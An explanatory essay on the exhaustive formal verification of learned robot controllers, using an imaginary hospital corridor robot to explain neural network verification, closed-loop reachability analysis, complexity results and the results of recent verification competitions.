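# Can exhaustive verification of learned robot controllers keep pace with their deployment among people?

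## What it means to verify a learned controller exhaustively

A learned controller is a neural network that turns measurements into commands for a machine. Engineers train it on recorded examples or by trial and error, usually in simulation, rather than writing its rules by hand. Robot-learning researchers call it a policy. Exhaustive verification means proving that the controller meets a precisely stated requirement in every situation in a defined set, including those nobody thought to try.

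Interest in such proofs has grown as robots have moved out of fenced factory cells. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) name household assistants, autonomous vehicles and medical assistants among the new uses of learned policies. They add that these policies are hard to analyse because of the same complexity that makes them capable enough for such work.

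### The corridor robot

A small robot delivering medicines along a hospital corridor could be controlled by a network that receives nine numbers ten times a second: seven distances from a laser scanner, the robot's own speed, and the speed at which the nearest thing ahead is approaching. The network returns one number, the speed at which the robot should travel. How the robot responds depends on its motors, wheels and load, and on the floor. Control engineers call this physical part the plant and describe it with equations of motion. The command changes the robot's speed, which changes the gap to whatever is ahead, and a tenth of a second later the network receives the new gap. The controller and plant together form the closed loop.

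The robot is imaginary, but real ones are similar. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) studfies a small wheeled research robot whose network also has nine inputs, seven of them laser distances, followed by two layers of sixteen neurons.

The requirement, or property, is that the gap ahead never falls below half a metre while the robot is moving. It applies only to a moving robot because a nurse may walk right up to one that has stopped, and no controller can prevent that.

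Write x(t) for the state at step t (the gap and the speeds), π for the network, and w(t) for the disturbance, meaning everything the designer cannot control, such as a slippery patch of floor or a visitor's next step. The plant model f gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

The claim to prove is then:

*For every starting state x(0) in X₀, and every sequence of disturbances in W, the run x(0), x(1), …, x(T) satisfies P.*

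*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) states this in a form a solver can work on and splits P into two parts. The "avoid" part requires that no run enters a set of unsafe states at any step up to T, and the "reach" part requires that every run arrives in a goal set. A useful specification needs both, because a robot that never leaves its charging dock satisfies the "avoid" part.

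Every symbol in the claim draws a boundary, and the proof stops at it.

- X₀ might contain only states with three metres of free corridor. The claim then does not cover a robot that rolls out of a lift and finds a bed forty centimetres away. Adding that state to X₀ does not help, since the moving robot is already in violation and the claim becomes false for every possible controller.
- W might let people approach at up to two metres a second. A running child is outside it.
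- f is somebody's model of the robot, perhaps with new brakes and an empty drawer.
- T is finite. A hundred steps are ten seconds, and the eleventh second is open.
- The steps themselves leave gaps. At 1.5 metres a second the robot travels fifteen centimetres between one check of P and the next.
- P concerns the gap ahead. A robot can satisfy it and still scrape someone with its side, or block the way of a resuscitation team.

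It is easy to prove something about the policy π and mistake it for a fact about the whole control loop. For example, one robot property in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rules out commands that would use up the clearance ahead within the next step. It compares the free distance ahead, minus a fixed 0.17, with the commanded speed multiplied by 0.015. The paper acknowledges that it cannot establish the robot's absolute safety and uses a list of such constraints instead.

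Suppose a verifier correctly proves that the corridor robot's network commands a full stop whenever the gap is below 0.8 metres. If the robot reaches that point at 1.5 metres a second, and its brakes slow it by one metre a second every second, it needs 1.5²/2, or about 1.13 metres, to stop. It hits the bed at roughly 0.8 metres a second, even though the network commands a full stop the whole way. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) accordingly separates properties of a network on its own from properties of the plant it controls.

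### What a million passed tests establish

Testing runs the robot in selected or randomly drawn situations and records the outcome. Falsification deliberately searches for one failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it as finding disturbances in the environment that make the system fail, and distinguish it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Manganaris and colleagues point out that falsification is logically the negation of verification. Verification has to show that P holds for all starting states and disturbances, whereas falsification needs only one combination for which P fails. An incomplete search can therefore falsify P, but if it finds no failure, it has not proved that P holds.

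Suppose the corridor robot passes a million randomly drawn simulated encounters without a violation. We can then be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about three in a million. A hundred robots that each meet someone two hundred times a day have twenty thousand encounters daily, so at three in a million the fleet would produce a violation about every seventeen days. The bound also assumes that simulated encounters occur in the same proportions as real ones. The tests also cover little of the input space. If each of the nine inputs is divided into just ten levels, there are a billion combinations, and a million tests can reach at most one in a thousand of them.

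A proof of the claim shows that the modelled robot commits no violations within X₀ and W. It gives no failure rate, and it supports no conclusion, even a probable one, about conditions outside X₀ and W or about a robot that differs from the model. Tests in a real corridor have an advantage here because each run involves the actual scanner, floor, software and visitors, which the proof replaces with assumptions. A proof is therefore not equivalent to a very large number of tests.

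Amir and colleagues provide the best concrete evidence that good test results can hide flaws. They trained many controllers for their robot and kept the 780 that reached a success rate of at least 96% during training. They then used a verifier to check whether each controller could ever drive forward into a close obstacle when it had room to turn away, and 752 could. Only two controllers passed both this check and three more for endless turning on the spot. A falsification method, which follows the network's gradients towards bad outputs, found 1,421 collision violations, compared with the verifier's 2,126.

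The checks covered any sensor reading that fitted the description, including configurations that a real building might seldom produce, so we can infer little from the count of 752 flawed controllers about how often they would crash. A 96% success rate also leaves room for ordinary failures. Still, the researchers confirmed some of the flaws on the physical robot, and the success rates had given no reason to prefer one controller to another.

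### Sound and complete

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns a definite answer. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Completeness alone can also be easy. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines it slightly differently, as confirming every property that is true, and notes that a heuristic search for failures is then complete if it returns "holds" whenever it finds none.

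Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they over-approximate, computing with a simpler set that contains everything the system can do and possibly more. If this larger set stays clear of the unsafe region, so does the robot. If it overlaps that region, the overlap may come only from behavior the robot can't produce, so the verifier must return "unknown" or refine the set.

For a hospital, a false "holds" is much worse than an "unknown", because it can put a dangerous robot on the ward, while an "unknown" causes delay. The annual competition for network verifiers similarly awards 10 points for a correct verdict and none for an "unknown" or a timeout, and it deducts 150 for a wrong verdict (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

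### The links of a full safety claim

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) use three lemmas to get from a proof about a network to a proof about any program that contains it. The first, and the only one a network verifier proves, is that the network has some property Ξ, stated in terms of its raw input and output numbers. The second is that any network with Ξ, combined with the code that converts real-world quantities into those numbers and back, has a property Φ stated in real-world quantities. The third is that any component with Φ makes the whole program satisfy Ψ, the original requirement. For the corridor robot, Ξ concerns nine scaled numbers, Φ concerns metres and metres per second, and Ψ concerns the delivery program.

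The conversion itself can produce false violations. Suppose the robot also received a signal that was 1 when a fire door was closed and 0 when it was open. Verifiers commonly allow every value from 0 to 1, because either-or conditions require more computation to check. They may then report a violation at 0.97, a value the robot never receives.

A robot also acts in a world outside its program, so a full safety claim needs at least these links:

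1. The network's output meets the stated condition for every allowed input.
2. The real robot, loaded and on a wet floor, moves in a way that the plant model and its disturbances allow.
3. The distances that reach the network match the true distances to within a stated error.
4. People move no faster and no more abruptly than W permits.
5. The software on the robot computes the function that the verifier analysed.

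Proving one of these links does not prove the other four. The robot that braked too late had a proof of the first link but no argument connecting it to the second. A robot whose laser beam passes through a glass door fails at the third, however good the proof about its network and its brakes. In the definition that Akinwande and colleagues use, the network acts directly on the true state, so a modeller who wants to account for sensor error has to add it.

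The fifth link can fail because computers round, which makes the order of operations matter. In a common number format with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes out as 1. A network adds up long lists of products, and different chips may add them in different orders. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the ideal network, computed with exact real numbers, and unsound for the network that runs. They then built deliberately malicious networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these misled every verifier they tested. In an honestly trained controller the discrepancies are usually tiny, and a few millimetres of extra margin in P would probably absorb them, but a hospital that does not trust its supplier cannot rely on that margin.

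Rounding is a problem for the competition organisers even when nobody exploits it deliberately. Ladner and colleagues explain that in earlier years the judges accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so two opposite verdicts on the same problem could in principle both count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the specification exactly, but a tool still avoids the penalty if its counterexample misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001.

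### Two senses of keeping pace

A verification method can keep pace with the size of controllers but not with the number of releases, sites and robots, or the reverse.

The people who build verification tools acknowledge that network size remains a limitation. After seven competitions, Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem. Akinwande and colleagues write that current solvers for closed loops do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomy applications. Manganaris and colleagues report that many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type, while leading robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, the architectures behind text and image generators. Verification also takes longer when it covers more time steps. For the robot that Amir and colleagues examined in 2022, whose network had 32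 hidden neurons, one-step questions usually took seconds, two-step questions minutes, and twelve-step questions hours. Some twelve-step questions were still unresolved at the twelve-hour limit.

Can one buy scale by asking for less? Manganaris and colleagues rank the main families of methods along this trade.

| Family | What it can prove | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete abstraction: replace the world with a finite map of states and check every path | The widest range of requirements, including endlessly repeated tasks | Poorest; the number of states explodes |
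| Reachability analysis: compute all states the loop can get into | Mainly "reach this, avoid that" | Moderate |
| Certificate functions: find a function of the state whose properties keep the system safe or stable | Mainly staying in a safe region, or settling down | Best of the three |

Run-time monitoring, which watches the robot as it works, and falsification stand outside the ranking. Both scale further and give weaker guarantees.

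"Strength" in this ranking mostly means the range of requirements a method can express. A certificate that has been proved valid is as certain as any other guarantee in the ranking. The corridor robot needs the first family of methods for "Visit the pharmacy and the ward again and again, and never enter the treatment room while it is occupied", but certificates can handle a requirement like "never come within half a metre while moving". Researchers usually train the certificate as a second neural network, and because training does not guarantee that it has the required properties, it must be verified too. According to the survey, progress on real-world robots is likely to come from carefully giving up some of the strong guarantees in exchange for scale.

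The second sense of keeping pace depends mainly on how often the controller or its surroundings change, and little on network size. A thousand identical robots with the same software need only one proof about the network, but a new release replaces π and needs a new proof. A new hospital may also change X₀, W and f, for example if it has a ramp or a children's ward. Commercial fleets already update in this way. In August 2026 Diligent Robotics (2026) announced a new version of its hospital delivery robot Moxi, drawing on five years of work in more than 25 hospitals. By the company's account, the robot's model improves with every deployment and feeds what it learns into software updates. For a fleet like that, a controller that engineers can re-verify overnight may be more useful than a larger one whose proof takes three months.

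## How a single neural network is checked

The first part of the corridor robot's safety claim concerns only the network, not the motors, floors or visitors. The network is a long but fixed formula, and the verifier has to determine whether any input in a given set can make its output cross a limit.

### Neurons that switch on and off

An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds the products and a fixed constant to get a sum z, and applies a simple function to z. Verifiers work best with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" when it isn't.

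If we knew which neurons were on, the check would be easy. A neuron that is on passes along a sum, and one that is off contributes nothing, so the network reduces to a single linear formula. Computers can quickly find the largest value of a linear formula within linear limits, even with thousands of variables.

Verification is difficult because neurons can switch on or off as the input varies within the allowed set. A verifier can often prove that a neuron stays on, or stays off, for every allowed input. Nearly all the effort goes into the neurons it can't settle this way.

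### A proof by hand

Here is a network with one input and two neurons:

r(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

We want to prove that r(x) never exceeds 0.6. We could confirm this by sketching the graph, which is flat at 0 until x = 0, climbs to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to 0 at x = 1. But nobody can sketch a function of nine inputs, so suppose we can't see the graph.

The method that needs the least computation is to work out the interval in which each part of the formula must lie. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's sum, x − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. So r can be at most 1 − 2·0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it combines the first neuron's output at x = 1 with the second neuron's output at x = 0.5 or below, and x can't have both values at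 once.

Linear relaxation avoids some of this by keeping x in the formula. It replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one on or above its graph and one on or below it. If the ReLU's input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1.

To bound r from above we need the upper line for the first neuron and, because the formula subtracts the second neuron, the lower line for that one:

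ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

ReLU(x − 0.5) ≥ α(x − 0.5)

Putting these together gives

r(x) ≤ (0.5 − 2α)x + 0.5 + α

We can choose the slope α, and the choice affects how tight the bound is. With α = 0, the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than intervals. With α = 1, it can reach 3, which is worse. With α = 0.25, the x cancels and the bound is 0.75 everywhere. This is the best possible slope, since the maximum is 1 − α for smaller slopes and 3α for larger ones.

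But 0.75 is still more than 0.6, so an incomplete verifier would return "unknown" at this point. The slack comes from the first neuron's upper line, which is at 0.75 when x = 0.5, while the neuron itself returns 0.5.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem. Cut the range at x = 0, where the first neuron switches.

- For x between −1 and 0, both neurons are off and r is exactly 0.
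- For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron is on, so it equals x and needs no upper line. The second is still undecided. The bound becomes r(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α, and α = 0.5 makes it 0.5 everywhere.

Both values are below 0.6, so the claim holds on the whole range, even though the second neuron is still undecided. Branch and bound can stop as soon as the bound is tight enough to prove the claim, often long before it has settled every neuron. Interval bounds with repeated halving of the range would also have proved the claim, but would have needed six pieces because the interval bound keeps failing just above x = 0.5.

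If the claim were that r never exceeds 0.4, no amount of splitting would prove it, because x = 0.5 gives r = 0.5. Verifiers therefore usually test inputs that seem likely to violate the claim, as well as computing bounds. For ReLU networks this combination is complete, at least in exact arithmetic, meaning that it eventually either proves the claim or finds a counterexample. Once the splits have fixed whether each neuron is active or inactive, the network is linear in that case and the bound is exact.

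### The same steps in a real verifier

α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose development team is based mainly at the University of Illinois, follows the same procedure. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, put every claim in the form F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. For the claim above, F(x) = 0.6 − r(x). The tool computes a linear function that lies below F throughout the box and takes its minimum, which is simple: use the lower end of the range for every input with a positive coefficient and the upper end for every other. In the example the minimum is −0.15 on the full range, which decides nothing, and 0.6 and 0.1 on the two halves.

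The tool replaces the last layer of neurons with lines written in terms of the layer before, then replaces that layer, and so on back to the input, so a deeper network needs more rounds of substitution. To draw the lines for a neuron, the tool first needs the range of that neuron's sum, which it gets from the earlier layers. A loose range in an early layer produces loose lines, which produce looser ranges in later layers, and this is one reason deeper networks are harder to verify.

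The letters in the name refer to two refinements. α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the tool adjusts by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. We found 0.25 by algebra, but a network with a hundred thousand undecided neurons has at least that many slopes to tune. β concerns splits. Cutting the input range makes sense with one input, or five, but an image has thousands, and halving the range of one pixel achieves very little. The verifier can instead split on a neuron, assuming in one case that it is on and in the other that it is off, and the β technique builds those assumptions into the bounds.

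The individual bounds are not especially tight. Exact solvers produce tighter ones but make poor use of graphics processors, and Li and colleagues attribute the tool's advantage to that hardware. They say it can process tens of thousands of subdomains at once, discarding large regions early and splitting the difficult ones until they are small enough for a coarse bound to settle.

The same method accepts any computation graph, meaning a function written as a sequence of elementary operations, so F can include equations of motion as well as the controller.

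### Why the cases multiply

Each undecided neuron can be on or off, so k of them allow up to 2^k patterns. Suppose the corridor robot's network has two layers of sixteen neurons, like the research robot that Amir and colleagues studied. If all 32 were undecided, there could be up to about 4.3 billion patterns, and checking them all at a thousand a second would take about fifty days. With 300 undecided neurons, the maximum number of patterns has 91 digits.

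That is an upper limit. The two neurons in r allow four patterns, but only three occur, because the second neuron can't be on while the first is off. In general, a single input and one layer of k neurons give at most k + 1 patterns, because each neuron switches at one input value. With more inputs, geometry rules out a much smaller share of the patterns. For nine inputs and sixteen neurons in the first layer, it rules out only about 23% of the 65,536 combinations.

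Branch and bound usually checks far fewer cases than there are patterns, but the number can still grow exponentially. For example, a verifier might have to show that a network adding up ten copies of r, each with its own input, never outputs a total above 6. The relaxed bound starts at 7.5. Splitting one copy's input at zero lowers that copy's share of the bound from 0.75 to 0.5 in one case and to 0 in the other. If the verifier keeps splitting until the bound in every case is at most 6, it produces 13 cases, far fewer than the 59,049 patterns that actually occur. With a hundred copies and a limit of 60, the same procedure needs about twelve billion cases.

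A person would notice that the copies are independent, bound each one separately, and finish after two hundred cases. A trained network usually can't be split this way, because its later layers mix everything together.

### What NP-completeness implies

A better algorithm probably could not avoid the explosion for every network. In *Reluplex*, a paper that introduced an early verifier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, in this case an input that violates the property. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

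The proof turns logic puzzles called 3-SAT into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and one neuron per clause. The neuron for the clause above is ReLU(b − a − c). It outputs 1 when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the only combination that makes the clause false, and 0 for the other seven. If the clause neurons add up to zero, every clause is true.

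But the network also accepts fractions, and setting every input to 0.5 makes every clause neuron return 0, whatever the puzzle. To rule out fractions, we use the function r from the worked example, which is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. We add a copy of r for each variable and require that the copies also add up to zero. An input that meets both conditions exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

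*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired flaws in the original NP-completeness proof. It also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with a single hidden layer and for very simple specifications, so designers can't avoid this difficulty by keeping a network shallow.

However, the theorem is about the networks of each size that are hardest to verify. It doesn't show how common they are, and there is no particular reason to expect a network trained to steer a robot to be one of them. Even networks built from hard puzzles may be manageable. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, who encoded a hundred random 3-SAT formulas with up to a hundred variables as networks, using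 one neuron per clause and two per variable. Three of the competing tools decided all hundred formulas.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built ReluSplitter, a program that turns a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify, because some neurons that used to stay on or off now switch. Ladner and colleagues include Li and Nguyen's benchmark in the 2026 competition. The difficulty of a check therefore depends on how the network's weights are arranged as well as on what the network does, and a manufacturer generally has to run the check to find out how long it will take.

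### Counting the unsafe inputs

A verifier can stop as soon as it finds one violation. It therefore gives the same verdict, "violated", for a controller that drives into an obstacle in one rare configuration and for one that does so in a third of all configurations. Someone choosing between two flawed controllers, or deciding where a shield must override the controller, would also want to know how much of the input space is unsafe, and where.

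*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines this problem as counting the inputs that violate a property. There are infinitely many real-valued inputs, so in practice one counts violations on a finite grid or measures the share of the input space that violates the property. For the false claim that r never exceeds 0.4, the unsafe inputs are those between 0.4 and 0.6, a tenth of the range. Ordinary verification can stop after trying x = 0.5, because that input violates the claim. To count violations, the verifier must find both edges of the unsafe region, and in nine dimensions these edges are surfaces that may have an enormous number of facets.

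Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp P"). This means it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions and, as far as anyone knows, harder than NP-complete problems. The result is to be expected from the puzzle construction, in which each violating input corresponds to one solution of the puzzle, so counting the violating inputs also counts the solutions. They offer an exact method and a randomized one that needs much less computation and gives a bound on the count that holds with a stated probability. Listing the unsafe regions is at least as hard as counting, since anyone with a list of regions that don't overlap can add up their sizes. Some tools attempt it on small networks. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexamples when its exact analysis finishes.

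Even a perfect count would not be a failure rate, since the robot may never receive some of the readings counted.

### What the tools managed in 2025 and 2026

The annual verification competition is the best public measure of progress in verifying neural networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the organisers ran the tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team could choose either 64 processor cores without a graphics processor or fewer cores with one. A benchmark is a set of related questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours. The aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark has 186 questions, which leaves 116 seconds for each. When researchers first posed those questions, answering them took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

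The regular track had sixteen benchmarks, each of which at least half of the teams had voted to include, and the extended track had nine. Seven tools were ranked. α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points. It decided every question in at least ten of the sixteen regular benchmarks. NeuralSAT (1,430.2), PyRAT (1,228.4) and CORA (987.2) came next, followed by NNV, nnenum and SobolBox.

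Nearly all the points that the winner, α,β-CROWN, lost came from one set of 200 questions about image classifiers. The organisers credited NNV with proofs for 190 of them and α,β-CROWN with counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 questions had both a proof and a counterexample. In a second scoring, which allowed for tiny rounding differences, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's answers as incorrect, and α,β-CROWN's score rose to the full 1,600. NNV's errors may come from its method for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

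The 2026 results, which the organisers presented in Lisbon on 24 July, cover thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN won again, deciding 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions and leaving about 6% undecided. The totals for 2025 and 2026 aren't directly comparable, because seven of the nine extended benchmarks of 2025 had moved into the regular track. Some individual benchmarks can be compared roughly, although the questions vary from year to year. The last two columns give the share of questions that α,β-CROWN decided, according to Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

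| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generators (new version in 2026) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 100% | 95% |
| Simple image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 85% | 84% |
| Deeper image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 65% | 80% |

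A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. In 2025 the winner decided all 21 questions about image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs could vary. It left 15% of the questions undecided for classifiers with about a million parameters, where hundreds or thousands of pixels could vary. The largest network in either year was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and in some of the questions about it only a single pixel could change.

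The usefulness of a proof also depends on the range of inputs it covers. MetaRoom, a benchmark of vision networks for indoor robots, has networks of up to 7.4 million parameters, and in 2025 the winner decided 99 of its 100 questions. The benchmark's designers give a camera shift of a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of the movements it covers, so a proof of that kind applies only to tiny changes in one view of one room.

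Even networks trained to be easy to verify can take a long time to check. For a new benchmark in 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six such classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds for each question. About 5% timed out. Making the network wider more than doubled the timeouts in one setting, from 658 to 1,433 per 10,000 questions, but barely changed them in another (134 and 132). The competition used sixty of these questions, deliberately over-representing the slow ones, and the winner decided 38.

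Kaulen also entered a deliberately plain tool, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but does not use branch and bound. It found 1,007 counterexamples, against the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, against 1,982. So showing that a network is unsafe is often easy, but most of the proofs needed a more elaborate method. The comparison is somewhat unfair to simple bounds, because the designers of several benchmarks had removed the questions that simple bounds could answer.

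Vibecheck, a newcomer, took second place in 2026, deciding 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Tools may improve quickly if a competitive verifier can be written in two months, but a hospital that relies on a "holds" result also has to trust the program that produced it. Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect or unsupported answer that year. One of them, Agate, returned 955, many of them because of a last-minute bug. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require each tool to output its proof so that an independent program can check it.

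The corridor robot's controller, with nine inputs and a few dozen neurons, is at the small end of what these tools handle. The control benchmarks show that the tools can check properties over the whole space of possible states as well as over small neighbourhoods. If checking one pass through this network were the whole problem, a developer could reasonably expect to recheck the controller after every software release.

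## Following the controller and the machine through time

A proof about a single pass through the corridor robot's network covers a tenth of a second. To cover ten seconds, a verifier has to follow the robot through a hundred rounds of reading, commanding and moving, from every allowed starting state.

A verifier could write out all hundred rounds as one large formula and check it like a single network, but the computation required grows quickly, as it did for the wheeled robot that Amir and colleagues examined. Reachability analysis instead takes the rounds one at a time. It computes the reachable set, which is all the states the closed loop can be in at a given moment, and starts the next round from that set. The computation then grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, but the analysis loses some precision in each one.

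Manganaris and colleagues distinguish forward reachable sets, which start from the robot's initial states, from backward ones, which start from the unsafe states and collect every state that can lead to them. A forward set shows whether the robot is safe from one chosen set of initial states, while a backward set divides all states into those from which safety is guaranteed and those from which it isn't. The results below all come from forward analysis.

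### One round of the analysis

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) note in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* that computing reachable sets exactly is generally intractable, even for a network on its own. Tools therefore over-approximate R(t), the true reachable set at step t, with a simpler set S(t), such as a box.

1. Enclose the network's output. The tool takes every state in S(t) and bounds the commands the network could give, often with linear bounds like those in the previous section.
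2. Enclose the plant's motion until the next command. The robot holds its command for a tenth of a second while it keeps moving. The tool bounds where the equations of motion can take it, for every state in S(t), every command from step 1 and every disturbance in W.
3. Compare the enclosure with the property. If it stays clear of the unsafe states, its end becomes S(t+1) and the next round begins.

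In step 2, tools that work in continuous time enclose the robot's motion throughout the tenth of a second, including the fifteen centimetres it can travel between one check of P and the next. If an enclosure touches the unsafe states, the tool returns "unknown".

### How the enclosure grows

Suppose the corridor robot is approaching a parked bed, and its network has learned to drive at (gap − 1) metres per second, where the gap is in metres, and to reverse if that number is negative. Assume the motors reach the commanded speed at once. If the robot starts between 1.5 and 2.5 metres from the bed, it slows down smoothly and never comes closer than one metre.

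In an analysis with plain intervals, the gap lies between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, so the command lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and in a tenth of a second the robot covers between 0.05 and 0.15 metres. The smallest possible new gap is 1.5 − 0.15 = 1.35 metres and the largest is 2.5 − 0.05 = 2.45 metres. The interval has widened from 1 metre to 1.1 metres.

The real range of positions has shrunk from 1 metre wide to 0.9. A robot that starts at 1.5 metres gets the slow command and ends at 1.45, while a robot that starts at 2.5 metres gets the fast command and ends at 2.35. The analysis went wrong by applying to the nearest robot the command that only the farthest robot receives.

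The same error recurs in every round, so the computed interval grows by 10% each time while the true one shrinks by 10%. In the eighth round the computed interval extends below half a metre, and the verifier has to stop after 0.8 seconds of motion. After five seconds the computed interval is 117 metres wide, while the true one is about 5 millimetres.

The cure is to remember how the command depends on the gap. If the tool keeps the command as a formula, the new gap is

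gap − 0.1·(gap − 1) = 0.9·gap + 0.1

and its range is exactly 1.45 to 2.35. A real network isn't a straight line, though, and real equations of motion bend, so a formula simple enough to carry along never fits perfectly. Many tools use Taylor models, which *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes as a polynomial plus an interval. The polynomial keeps track of how the state depends on where the robot started, and the interval bounds whatever the polynomial misses. The price is that the number of terms grows combinatorially with the number of variables and the order of the polynomial. A third-order polynomial has at most 10 terms in two variables and 455 in twelve.

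The shape of the enclosure causes another loss, called wrapping error. If we turn a square by 45 degrees and draw an upright square around it, the new square has twice the area. If a plant turned its states by 45 degrees in every round, the area of an upright box around them would grow about a thousandfold in ten rounds, even if the true set never grew. Akinwande and colleagues, whose tool CLIPPER reports its sets as upright boxes, think this is probably why CLIPPER does worse than the tool CORA on benchmarks where a vehicle turns. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, which have parallel opposite faces and can tilt with the set, and a curved variant.

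A tool can also lose information when it passes a set between the plant analysis and the network analysis, because the two often suit different representations. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2022), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, found that converting between representations in every control cycle discards dependencies, and that the accumulated error soon makes the result useless. Their remedy changes the conversion without altering either analysis.

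The growth can be much faster than 10% a round. In an experiment in *POLAR* (2021), the verifier Verisig 2.0 spent more than five hours on the first three control steps of a small drone. At the fourth step, the error terms in its bounds on the controller's output reached 10¹⁵.

Undecided neurons caused nearly all the work in the previous section, but on the benchmarks that Akinwande and colleagues tried, most of the error that mattered came from enclosing the plant. Their tool estimates at each point whether splitting a neuron or a range of states would gain more, and it never split a neuron. In a car benchmark whose controller has 500 neurons, only seven were undecided in the first pass. A faster network verifier would therefore help very little for controllers of this size.

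### Why tools cut the starting set into pieces

The error in the parked-bed example grows by a fixed factor each round, so a narrower starting interval takes longer to become useless. Cutting the metre into ten slices of ten centimetres and analysing each separately delays the first failure from round 8 to round 25. A proof for the full five seconds takes 117 slices, and every further second multiplies that number by about 2.6.

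Tools with tighter enclosures need fewer pieces. In TORA, a standard benchmark, a rotating weight has to steady a cart on a spring. The system has four state variables, each with a starting range 0.1 wide. In 2026 JuliaReach cut the set of starting states into 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 boxes to prove that the cart stays within bounds for 20 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops, needed 12 boxes.

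Some methods use the pieces more efficiently. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) uses a coarse grid to bound the network and a finer one to follow the motion, which avoids analysing the network again for every small box. Akinwande and colleagues' tool can split the reachable set at later steps as well as at the start. With 96 pieces on each of two benchmarks, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set did, but took 15 to 25% more computing time.

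### Four tools and twelve benchmarks

The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for closed loops with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth edition. The four tools that took part were CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax (from the Georgia Institute of Technology). The organisers ran all of them on the same 64-core server and chose not to rank them.

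The twelve benchmarks are small by the standards of the previous section. No controller has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The starting sets are often small too. The car in the unicycle benchmark starts within a patch five centimetres square, with its heading known to about half a degree.

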